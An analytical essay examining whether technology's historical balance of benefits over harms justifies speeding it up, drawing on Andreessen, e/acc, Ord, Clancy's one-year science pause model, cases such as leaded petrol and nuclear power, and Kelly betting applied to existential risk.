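# Whether technology's record of more benefit than harm justifies accelerating it

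## The argument for continuing, and the terms it needs

According to the argument from the record, technology should continue because its benefits have so far exceeded its harms. People often use this argument to defend new technologies against restriction, and few dispute the history behind it. Most people now live longer and in less poverty than their ancestors did, technology accounts for much of the change, and civilisation has survived the accidents, poisonings and wars that came with it. Critics mostly accept this history but doubt that it settles what to do about technologies whose worst outcomes could not be repaired.

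The dispute is at least as old as nuclear weapons. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann published the essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Von Neumann argued that the danger lies in technological power itself rather than in any single invention. The most hopeful answer he could find was an appeal to the record, that humanity had faced similar tests before and "seems to have a congenital ability to come through". Much recent writing focuses mainly on artificial intelligence, though the argument is about technology in general.

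### The premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology's benefits have exceeded its harms.
2. Its harms have been recoverable: society could repair the damage, learn and carry on.
3. The future will resemble the past in both respects.
4. A process with a positive balance should continue.

So technology should continue, and should speed up.

The blogger Scott Alexander states the first two premises plainly in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. Alexander writes that the benefits of science and technology "are much greater than their harms", then lists some losing bets, including leaded petrol, the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer, and thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects. Alexander adds that "Society (mostly) recovered from all of these", but rejects the general conclusion, making an exception for any technology that could destroy the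 world, because pursuing it stakes everything on one bet.

Writers seldom state the third premise. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post, does so, arguing that progress has been largely good for society, which "gives us evidence that this trend will continue into the future". The premise covers two trends, that benefits have outweighed harms and that the harms have been recoverable. Evidence that one will continue is not necessarily evidence that the other will.

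Defenders of the fourth premise usually cite cases where people stopped something useful. Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s because they feared meltdowns and weapons proliferation. Aaronson argues that they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis. Alexander agrees about nuclear power. The case shows that stopping a technology can also harm people, and those harms should be counted, but it does not show that continuing is always better.

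### The advocates

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made one of the best-known recent versions of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can last as a source, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He then lists problems that inventions solved, including starvation (the Green Revolution) and pandemics (vaccines), and concludes that there is no material problem, whether nature or technology created it, "that cannot be solved with more technology".

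That generalisation takes the place of both premises 2 and 3. If technology can always repair the harm it causes, then every harm is recoverable, including future ones. But a list of solved problems cannot establish that all problems are soluble, and every problem on Andreessen's list left people alive to solve it.

Andreessen also argues for much more than continuing. The manifesto endorses accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and treats the deaths that a delayed AI might have prevented as a form of murder. It lists "existential risk" among the labels used in a campaign of demoralisation. It also names as an enemy the Precautionary Principle, the rule that society should guard against serious harms before anyone has proved them, and claims that the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". Andreessen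 therefore leaves the possibility of an unrecoverable disaster out of the comparison of benefits and harms. Andreessen invests in technology companies and, as Nielsen remarks, is not a disinterested observer. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the case in January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about the essay.

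Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reaches a similar conclusion from physics. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out its reasoning. Jezos and bayeslord argue that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy, and that life, intelligence and markets are successive forms of this adaptation. They then borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. In their view, regulators work from simple models and partial information, and their controls suppress variance, so a controlled society eventually falls behind one that experiments freely. The movement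 therefore regards holding civilisation in its present state as "a recipe for catastrophic failure" and wants to speed adaptation up.

This reasoning would give premise 3 a mechanism, where others have only a trend, but it has two weak points. First, Fisher's theorem concerns a population in which fitter members replace less fit ones. Firms and products form such a population, but there is only one human civilisation, with no other to replace it if an experiment on the whole of it fails. Second, the reasoning depends on inferring what people should want from what the universe favours. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. Even if the doctor's facts about ecology were all right, they would not justify withholding treatment.

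Progress studies, a looser movement that examines why living standards rise and how to raise them further, makes the case in a milder tone. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, finished serialising *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in late 2025, and MIT Press is to publish a revised version. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, he measures progress by human flourishing, borrowing the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of life, health, happiness, freedom, knowledge, love and richness of experience. He calls the right attitude "solutionism", which Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control* describes as optimism that acknowledges risks and works to solve them. According to Freethink's *Jason Crawford* page, the book closes with a programme to reform the laws, institutions and culture that once powered progress. Crawford's case is harder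 to dismiss than Andreessen's because he admits the risks, but he still assumes that people will either foresee each problem or get the chance to solve it afterwards.

### From "continue" to "speed up"

None of the four premises concerns speed. That a medicine helps every patient at the usual dose is no evidence for doubling the dose. Technology's record comes from development at past speeds, with whatever time those speeds allowed for finding faults and writing rules. To conclude that society should go faster, an advocate needs a fifth premise, that reaching given technologies sooner would itself make things better.

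The philosopher Toby Ord has examined that premise most closely. In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he imagines a burst of progress that leaves every field a year ahead of where it would have been. Because quality of life generally rises over time, reaching each later stage a year early makes life better at most later dates, which favours speed. But Ord argues that the benefit depends on whether humanity's end also comes a year earlier. If it does, people live through the same history a year early and gain no extra time when life is best.

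Advocates have filled the gap in different ways. Andreessen points to people who will die waiting for new technology. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in the forum discussion *Does XR consider tech progress default-good or default-bad?*, appeals to safety. He argues that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to protect itself adequately, and that faster growth would shorten this period. One might also value benefits more the sooner they come. Ord, quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*, objects that this last defence would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" if general progress proved bad once later benefits were given equal weight.

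Someone who accepts the whole record can therefore still draw any of four conclusions:

- **Continue:** let technology develop at about its present pace.
- **Accelerate everything:** bring all technologies forward, as Andreessen and e/acc want.
- **Accelerate selectively:** bring some technologies forward relative to others, protective ones above all.
- **Pause:** halt some or all development for a time, or, in a milder form, slow it down.

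Some supporters of selective acceleration share much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My techno-optimism* that delaying technology is very harmful, but that AI differs fundamentally from other technology. He proposes accelerating defensive technology. Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means accelerating safety and capabilities together.

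In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) attacked the proposal. Then Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defended a slower pace on accelerationist grounds, under the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants the technology as soon as possible can therefore want its builders to slow down for now. The wider debate continued in October, when Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On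 AI*, answered Pinker's arguments that AI might not be so dangerous.

### Expected value and hazard rate

The "positive balance" in premise 4 can mean either the sum of what has already happened, as in premise 1, or the expected value of what comes next. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The two can differ, since a gambler who is well ahead for the evening may still face bad odds on the next hand. A decision about the future needs the expected value.

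Suppose a new pesticide has a 90 per cent chance of bringing benefits worth £100 million and a 10 per cent chance of doing £300 million of damage. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or £60 million, so somebody who goes by expected value would approve it. If a tenth of a percentage point moves from the good outcome to a disaster costing £100 billion, the expected value drops to about minus £40 million. The two pesticides would still have the same results in 999 cases out of 1,000, so a technology can have a positive past total and a negative expected value.

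The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Added up over time, it gives the cumulative risk, H, and the chance of survival is e^−H. A constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is easy to overlook, since the odds in any given year are 999 to 1 against a catastrophe. Over a century, however, H reaches 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance of survival falls to e^−0.1, or about 90.5 per cent. The remaining 9.5 per cent is a little below the range of 10 to 20 per cent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, called fairly typical among people who had estimated the risk to humanity's future this century. He warned that such estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement.

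### Kinds of harm

Harm is recoverable, however large, if society can repair the damage, learn from it and carry on. An air crash is a clear example because, although people die, investigators find the fault and designers correct it. Leaded petrol is a borderline case because society recovered after governments withdrew it, but some children were left with permanent brain damage. Alexander's qualifier "(mostly)" has to account for them.

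Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo at an acceptable cost, whether or not humanity survives it. It can be small. Bostrom classifies risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and he counts the loss of one species of beetle as imperceptible. Global warming is a borderline case because its reversibility depends largely on what cost is acceptable. Crawford wants humanity to control the climate with what the Foresight Institute calls a "thermostat for the Earth". If engineers could build one cheaply, much of the warming would become reversible, though the species lost in the meantime would not return.

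A global catastrophic harm is one that seriously damages human wellbeing across the world. The 1918 influenza pandemic clearly did this, even though, as Bostrom points out, it barely shows on a graph of world population. COVID-19 is closer to a borderline case. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the lasting effects of such a pandemic on education, the economy and culture should arguably count, along with the deaths, when judging the scale of the catastrophe.

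An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes Bostrom's 2008 grid, on which an existential risk had to be terminal in intensity and affect people now alive as well as every generation that could come to exist. Bostrom's 2013 version requires crushing harm to all or almost all future generations, so a dark age that lasts for centuries and then ends does not qualify.

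Premature extinction is the clear example of an existential catastrophe. Greaves also considers a borderline case, a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to take power and seems likely to last for ever. If an existential catastrophe must actually destroy most of the future's value, nobody living under the dictatorship could be certain that one had occurred, because the dictatorship might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, under which the takeover counts as soon as it makes a good future improbable enough.

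Two features of these definitions help the accelerationist. Bostrom includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, so a pause that became permanent could itself be an existential catastrophe. And neither Bostrom nor Greaves requires *Homo sapiens* to survive, provided that what replaces it has the qualities that made humans matter. Greaves names intelligence and sentience. Jezos and bayeslord, who hold no allegiance to biological life, say we need not worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, the future they want to hasten could be one that Greaves would count as lost.

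### The asymmetry in the record

The argument starts from an asymmetry in technology's record. The benefits are large and widely shared; Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to society. The harms, and the risks of harm, fall short of ending humanity's future. This asymmetry is weaker than premise 2 because it allows for harms that are beyond repair, such as the extinction of a species or lead damage in childhood. An advocate can retreat to the weaker claim that no technology has yet caused an existential catastrophe, but can then rely only on that claim in premise 3.

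Each premise leaves a question open. The first doesn't settle how to total the benefits and harms, or how much of the surplus is due to technology and how much to the laws and institutions that made it safe. The second depends on whether people recovered because the harms were recoverable or because they were lucky. The third leaves open whether a record that doesn't include the new risks, which Bostrom describes as "threats we have no track record of surviving", can be evidence about them. The fourth leaves open whether a positive expected value is reason enough to continue when one of the possible losses would rule out every later gain. Anyone who wants to go faster must also say whether speed would bring forward only the benefits or that loss too.

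## When benefits outweigh harms that can be repaired

The argument that technology's record justifies accelerating it is most likely to succeed if every harm from technology can be repaired, because a bad result then does damage but never rules out later gains. Even then, whether it succeeds depends on how large the gains are and who is harmed to achieve them.

### What people have gained

Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 56.1 years in 1970 to 72.8 in 2019, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). Over the same period, income per person, adjusted for prices, nearly tripled from $5,760 to $16,552. Children gained the most. Around 1800, about four in ten died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in 25 do.

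Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, report that infant deaths in the United States fell from 100 per 1,000 births in 1915 to 5.6 in 2017. In 1900, 18 per cent of American boys died before their first birthday, whereas at 2005 death rates 18 per cent of males die by age 62. Income per person is about 25 times what it was in 1820.

It is harder to say how much of this came from technology. Clancy credits science with about 56 per cent of the gain in life expectancy. He relies partly on studies of child deaths that attribute 68 to 80 per cent of the improvement to "technical progress", but the term covers whatever income, female education and the number of doctors don't explain. Jones and Summers note that some of the largest gains came from public works such as clean water supplies, though engineers built these because research had shown that germs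 cause disease. No calculation cleanly separates the contributions of science and government.

### The return on research

Jones and Summers start from a thought experiment. A country stops all research and development for one year, then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research budget, but it also reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so its income in each later year is lower by one year's growth. The ratio of benefit to cost is therefore

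(g / r) / (x / y),

where g is the growth rate, x/y is the share of national income that goes on research, and r is the discount rate, the annual rate at which later gains count for less. For the United States, g is about 1.8 per cent and x/y about 2.7 per cent. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent 1.8 per cent gain is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 per cent of one year's income. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives 13.3, so a dollar of research returns about $13.

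The method has an advantage over case studies of successful inventions because total research spending includes failed projects. But it credits research with all growth and assumes the benefits arrive at once. A 20-year delay would cut the return to $4.90 per dollar. If new ideas are useful only once firms build them into machines and buildings, the cost of innovation rises from 2.7 to as much as 9 per cent of national income and the return falls to $4. Other corrections raise the return, because official statistics understate improvements in products and national income leaves out most of the value of living longer. Jones and Summers tried many combinations of corrections and found it difficult to get a return below $4, while some combinations gave more than $20.

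These are average returns, but the case for speeding technology up depends on the return on additional research. If each additional researcher adds as much to growth as the last, this return equals the average. If researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work, an extra dollar earns less, with estimates ranging from $3.70 to $11.40.

The calculation includes benefits more fully than harms. Lead poisoning affects national income only if it reduces output, and money spent cleaning up pollution counts as income. But even with costs at 9 per cent of income, the uncounted harm from each year's innovation would have to be worth about 27 per cent of a year's national income to cancel the surplus.

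### Mistakes and their repair

American garages began selling leaded petrol in 1923, after Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines knocking. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year, so the danger of large doses was clear early on. It took about half a century to establish how exhaust fumes were harming everyone else. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industry had raised the lead in people's bodies far above natural levels, and in the 1970s the United States began to remove lead from petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The lead in people's blood fell steeply once governments acted, but McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that the lasting damage to Americans alive in 2015 came to 824 million IQ points, or between two and three each.

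Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that replaced toxic and flammable gases from about 1930. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased CFCs out. The gases last for decades, so scientists conducting an international assessment in 2022 did not expect ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The ozone layer's recovery does not undo the harm to people who developed skin cancer while it was depleted.

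Thalidomide caused harm much faster. A West German company put it on sale in 1957, doctors linked it to missing and shortened limbs in babies in 1961, and the company withdrew it that November. By then it had injured more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died soon after birth. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Congress tightened the law on new medicines in 1962. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer.

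Much of the difference between the three cases is how long the harm lasted. Thalidomide's effects were visible at birth, and one company could stop selling it within days. Lead lowered each child's IQ by a few points, a loss no parent could see, and its manufacturers disputed the evidence for decades. Chemists warned about CFCs before anyone had observed the damage, but the gases already in the air kept destroying ozone after factories stopped making them.

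### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

Nuclear power is Aaronson's example of harmful caution, and the best-documented one. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths, oil 18 and gas 3. Hydropower causes 1.3, wind 0.04, nuclear 0.03 and solar 0.02.

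The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Some estimates for Chernobyl are far higher, but even 60,000 deaths there would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.64 deaths per TWh, under 3 per cent of coal's. The coal figure is probably too low, because it comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have good pollution controls. Our World in Data calculates that newer research on air pollution would multiply the fossil-fuel rates by four to nine, but its *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses the 2007 rates for lack of better ones.

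Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate what would have happened if the plants had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An early version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated that the closures caused 1,100 extra deaths a year and had a total cost of about $12 billion a year. The published version gives a lower cost, €3 billion to €8 billion, but deaths from air pollution still account for most of it. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that only somebody who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident could consider the closures worthwhile.

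Closing reactors in Japan after the Fukushima accident made electricity more expensive, so people heated their homes less and more of them died in cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi calculate that these deaths probably exceeded those from the accident within four years, if the whole country followed the pattern they found. They count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. It would have taken longer with Our World in Data's higher toll for the accident. On either count, most of the accident's deaths resulted from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

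Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports a much larger estimate by economists, that the reaction to Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants and that people in democratic countries lost 318 million years of life as a result. This estimate deserves less weight because the economists assume that countries would otherwise have kept building plants at the earlier rate. American orders for reactors had already dried up before 1986, partly because of cost.

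In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He later developed the thesis into a theory that contrasts two policies. Under trial and error, people try a technology, accept small harms and correct what goes wrong. Under trial without error, nobody may introduce a technology until its promoters have solved the problems it might cause.

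Wildavsky objects to the second policy on the grounds that people discover most hazards by encountering them. A society that permits no errors has fewer to learn from, so it copes worse with dangers nobody foresaw. Suppressing a risk in one place may also move it elsewhere, as happened when Germany replaced reactors with coal. Adding a precaution doesn't necessarily make a system safer, either. Wildavsky and Nichols warn in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a reactor's safety systems can interfere with one another.

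Thalidomide shows the limits of this argument, since Kelsey spared American families harm by keeping the drug off the market. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, and argues only that learning from error is usually better. The nuclear evidence is also limited, since strict regulation may be part of the reason reactors have killed few people. The figures show that replacing existing reactors with coal was a mistake, but not which safety rules were unnecessary.

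### When a positive balance is enough

Trial and error works well enough to justify continuing when four conditions hold.

The first is that society adopts many technologies whose results are largely independent. Suppose the net gain from each new technology follows a bell curve with an average of 1 unit and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 5. A single technology then has a 42 per cent chance of doing more harm than good. A hundred independent ones have an average total gain of 100 and a spread of only 5 × √100 = 50, because good and bad surprises partly cancel, so the chance of an overall loss falls to about 2 per cent. But if the results have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because many products rely on the same faulty component, the spread rises to about 228 and the chance of an overall loss to about 33 per cent.

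Losses must also have a limit, because an average is a poor guide when a single accident can determine almost all of it. Hydropower has killed about 176,000 people since 1965, and some 171,000 of them died when China's Banqiao dam failed in 1975. Without that failure, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 per terawatt-hour, the same as wind's.

Somebody also has to notice the harm, and somebody must have the power to stop its cause. Leaded petrol met neither condition for decades. No single country could have protected the ozone layer from CFCs, so the power to stop them depended on a treaty. Stopping the cause must also end the harm reasonably soon, which it cannot do if the substance persists or the technology can spread without its makers.

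Most consumer products, medicines and industrial machines meet these conditions, at least where regulators are competent. The first two premises of the argument are quite strong in these cases. Delay means losing some of the benefits, and those who support it should have to justify that loss.

### Gainers and losers

A technology that does more good than harm overall may still leave some people worse off. A child who breathed lead from car exhaust beside a busy road may have belonged to a family without a car. Economists often judge such cases by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Suppose a factory brings its customers £10 million of benefits and its neighbours £2 million of harm. The customers could pay the neighbours £2 million and keep £8 million,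 so the factory passes the test even if the customers pay nothing.

Critics question why compensation that is never paid should justify a real loss. Even if it were paid, it could not compensate someone who has died. When losses are measured in money, the test also tends to favour putting hazards near poor people, because they will usually accept less money than rich people to put up with the same risk.

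The objection from consent goes further, because people may object to a risk that others imposed on them even if they come out ahead. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient, for example, wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. Airline passengers accept the risk of flying, but nobody asked the children who breathed lead, and they were too young to agree.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, but that this right has exceptions. If it were absolute, nobody could drive a car. In his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this standard, since drivers endanger one another but share the benefits of travel. Leaded petrol probably doesn't, since a safer additive could have given the children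 who suffered most nearly all the same benefits. A large total benefit is not enough, because the system must work to the advantage of each person exposed.

Hicks answered the complaint about uncompensated losses by arguing that people who lose from one change usually gain from others, so almost everyone should end up ahead over a long series of changes. The worldwide rise in life expectancy supports him and may even satisfy Hansson in many cases. But his argument fails for people who die early and for communities that lose repeatedly because they live where new roads and factories are built.

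Defenders of technology can also point out that refusing a technology imposes risks. The Germans who breathed extra coal smoke when nuclear reactors closed did not consent to the closures, and not all of the reactors' neighbours had consented to their construction. A rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid both. This argument works well against giving everyone a veto, but it is a weak reply to people who ask for warnings, fair sharing of risks and actual compensation. If the surplus is as large as Jones and Summers calculate, society can afford to compensate those who lose.

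### Clancy's one-year pause

Clancy has made the most detailed attempt to weigh the historical benefits of science against a specific future danger. He wrote his report as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether to fund faster science. He considers the danger that advances in biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period after this becomes possible the "time of perils", and uses the phrase only for biological dangers.

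Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause delays the time of perils by a year. Clancy estimates that discoveries take about 20 years to become technology in leading countries and another 54 to reach the average person, so the losses from the pause begin 74 years later. Economic growth then drops for one year from 1 per cent to only 0.75 per cent, because much invention could continue using older science. Health falls about seven months behind where it would have been. By contrast, a dangerous virus made in one country could reach the rest within weeks.

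To compare income with health, Clancy values one year of healthy life as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year. He also gives later benefits less weight, because he assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps through AI, that past trends are no longer a guide.

In a simplified version of the calculation, a parent has a child just as the dangerous period begins. An extra year of science adds a risk d of losing both the child's life and the grandchild's, an expected loss of 2d lifetimes. The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild receives them. They amount to about 0.125 per cent of a lifetime's wellbeing from higher income and 0.261 per cent from better health, or 0.386 per cent in total. The expected loss equals this gain when d is about 0.2 per cent a year.

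Clancy takes his estimates of the real risk from a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions he uses. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. The two groups exchanged arguments before giving their final answers, but still disagreed widely. By Clancy's calculation, the superforecasters' answers imply an extra annual risk of death of 0.0021 per cent, equivalent to a year of COVID-19 like 2021 every 48 years. The experts' answers imply 0.0385 per cent, or such a year every two and a half years.

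He calculates the return on science spending with two models. In the simple model, better health permanently raises the population growth rate, and the wellbeing of the extra people is counted. In the more realistic one, the number of births is fixed and gains in health become harder to achieve. Each return is the wellbeing from a dollar spent on science, as a multiple of the wellbeing from giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

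| Forecast | Extra risk of death per year | Return, simple model | Return, realistic model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

On either forecast, science is well worth continuing. The extra risk of death would have to reach 0.15 per cent a year in the simple model, or 0.13 per cent in the realistic one, before a pause became better. The higher threshold equals a catastrophe that kills half of humanity every 320 years. Assuming that the dangerous period starts immediately lowers the simple model's return on the experts' forecast only from 239 to 227. If the dangerous discoveries have already happened, so that a pause could not delay them, the return rises to 305.

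All these results assume that civilisation survives. Clancy also considers the possibility that an engineered virus ends it, which would destroy whatever value the future would have had after present trends no longer hold. He puts the annual risk of this at 1 in 625,000 based on the superforecasters' answers and about 1 in 4,375 based on the experts'.

These risks look small, but the benefit is small too. Clancy's figures for the realistic model and the superforecasters' forecast imply that a year of science is worth about 3 per cent of one year's wellbeing for everyone now alive, or 11 days. That benefit equals the expected loss from a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the future if the future is worth about 19,000 years of the world's present wellbeing. If it is worth more, the pause is better. On the experts' forecast, the threshold falls to 95 years. In the simple model, the thresholds are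 about 91,000 years on the superforecasters' forecast and 472 years on the experts'.

The answer now depends on which forecasters are right and how much the distant future counts. Clancy estimates the value of a future with a steady population and 1 per cent growth. That future is worth the experts' figure of 95 years at a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' figure of 19,000 years at a rate of 0.05 per cent. The lowest rate in the American government's guidance on long-term policy, 1.1 per cent, lies between the two. At that rate, science should continue if the superforecasters are right and pause if the experts are.

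Clancy concludes that people should generally promote science and reduce its dangers as separate aims. He gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If they are wrong, he sees an even chance that the pace of science still affects when the danger arrives, and an even chance that faster science would not produce defences that shorten the period of danger. Multiplying the 1 in 4 chance that they are wrong by these two chances gives a chance of about 6 per cent that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

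Clancy acknowledges that losses in the 6 per cent of cases could outweigh gains in the rest, but he doesn't calculate whether they do, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. A rough calculation is possible with his numbers. A 6 per cent chance of the experts' extinction risk, combined with the superforecasters' much smaller risk in the cases where they are right, comes to about 1 in 65,000. That lowers the threshold from 19,000 years of present wellbeing to roughly 2,000, ignoring cases where faster science makes extinction less likely. Someone who expects civilisation to last much longer than 2,000 years, and who counts later lives equally, could accept every benefit in Clancy's model and still prefer the pause.

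## Why repeated good bets can end in ruin

Under either forecast in Clancy's model, science does more good than harm on average, provided that civilisation survives. A few enormous gains can make an average favourable even when most people who take the same bet repeatedly lose everything. The mathematics comes from gambling and investment.

### The coin game

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, Alexander imagines a casino that offers one bet a day on a coin flip. A player with $1,000 can stake any part of it, and a win doubles the stake. The player is slightly psychic and guesses right 75 per cent of the time, so each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average.

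Staking everything each time gives the highest average. After five flips, a player who has won every time has $32,000 and everyone else has nothing. The chance of five wins is 0.75^5, or 23.7 per cent, so the average is about $7,594 and the chance of having nothing is 76 per cent. After 50 flips the average is about $640 billion, but fewer than one player in a million still has any money.

In 1956 John Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, published a rule for choosing the stake. Suppose the player always stakes a fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and over many flips the share of wins approaches 75 per cent. The logarithm of wealth therefore grows per flip by about

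G(f) = 0.75 ln(1 + f) + 0.25 ln(1 − f).

This is largest where its slope is zero, which happens when

0.75 / (1 + f) = 0.25 / (1 − f).

The solution is f = 0.5, so the player should stake half. For any double-or-nothing bet with probability p of winning, the fraction to stake is 2p − 1, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains.

Over 40 flips with 30 wins, a player who stakes half their money each time turns $1,000 into about $187,000. A player who stakes 90 per cent ends the same run with $23, even though that stake raises wealth by an average of 45 per cent per flip. G is zero at a stake of about 84 per cent. A player who keeps staking more than that, even if never everything, is certain to see their wealth dwindle towards nothing in the long run. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) credits the mathematician Edward Thorp with proving that such a boundary exists.

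Mistakes about the odds make this more likely. If the player really guesses right only 60 per cent of the time, staking half shrinks wealth by about 3 per cent per flip. Even correct odds don't rule out heavy losses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation in which 1,000 investors each made 700 bets with a 14 per cent advantage, using Kelly's rule. 870 of the investors finished ahead, but one went from $1,000 to $18. That investor could keep betting and perhaps recover, but someone left with nothing could not.

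### What a technology puts at stake

Alexander applies this to civilisation. He argues that most technologies stake only part of what humanity has, but pursuing one that could destroy the world "is betting 100%".

He compares two worlds that each try ten technologies, every one equally likely to go well or badly. If the ten resemble nuclear power, a handful of people probably die in freak accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. If they resemble AI as he sees it, humanity survives only if all ten go well, and the chance of that is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The even odds are for illustration, and readers who think the danger from AI is tiny have no reason to accept them. But the example does show that the same odds can be acceptable for one kind of technology and disastrous for another.

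Some readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, thought he had applied Kelly's rule the wrong way round. One argued that refusing a technology altogether is the real all-in bet, because it makes sense only if the technology is certain to be bad. But a society can usually reverse a refusal later, unlike extinction. The objection is stronger where the technology would prevent another catastrophe. Suppose humanity faces a 1 per cent chance of ruin from another source, and a new technology would halve that chance but add a 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin itself. The technology would raise the chance of survival from 99 to about 99.4 per cent, so somebody who cares only about avoiding ruin should want it.

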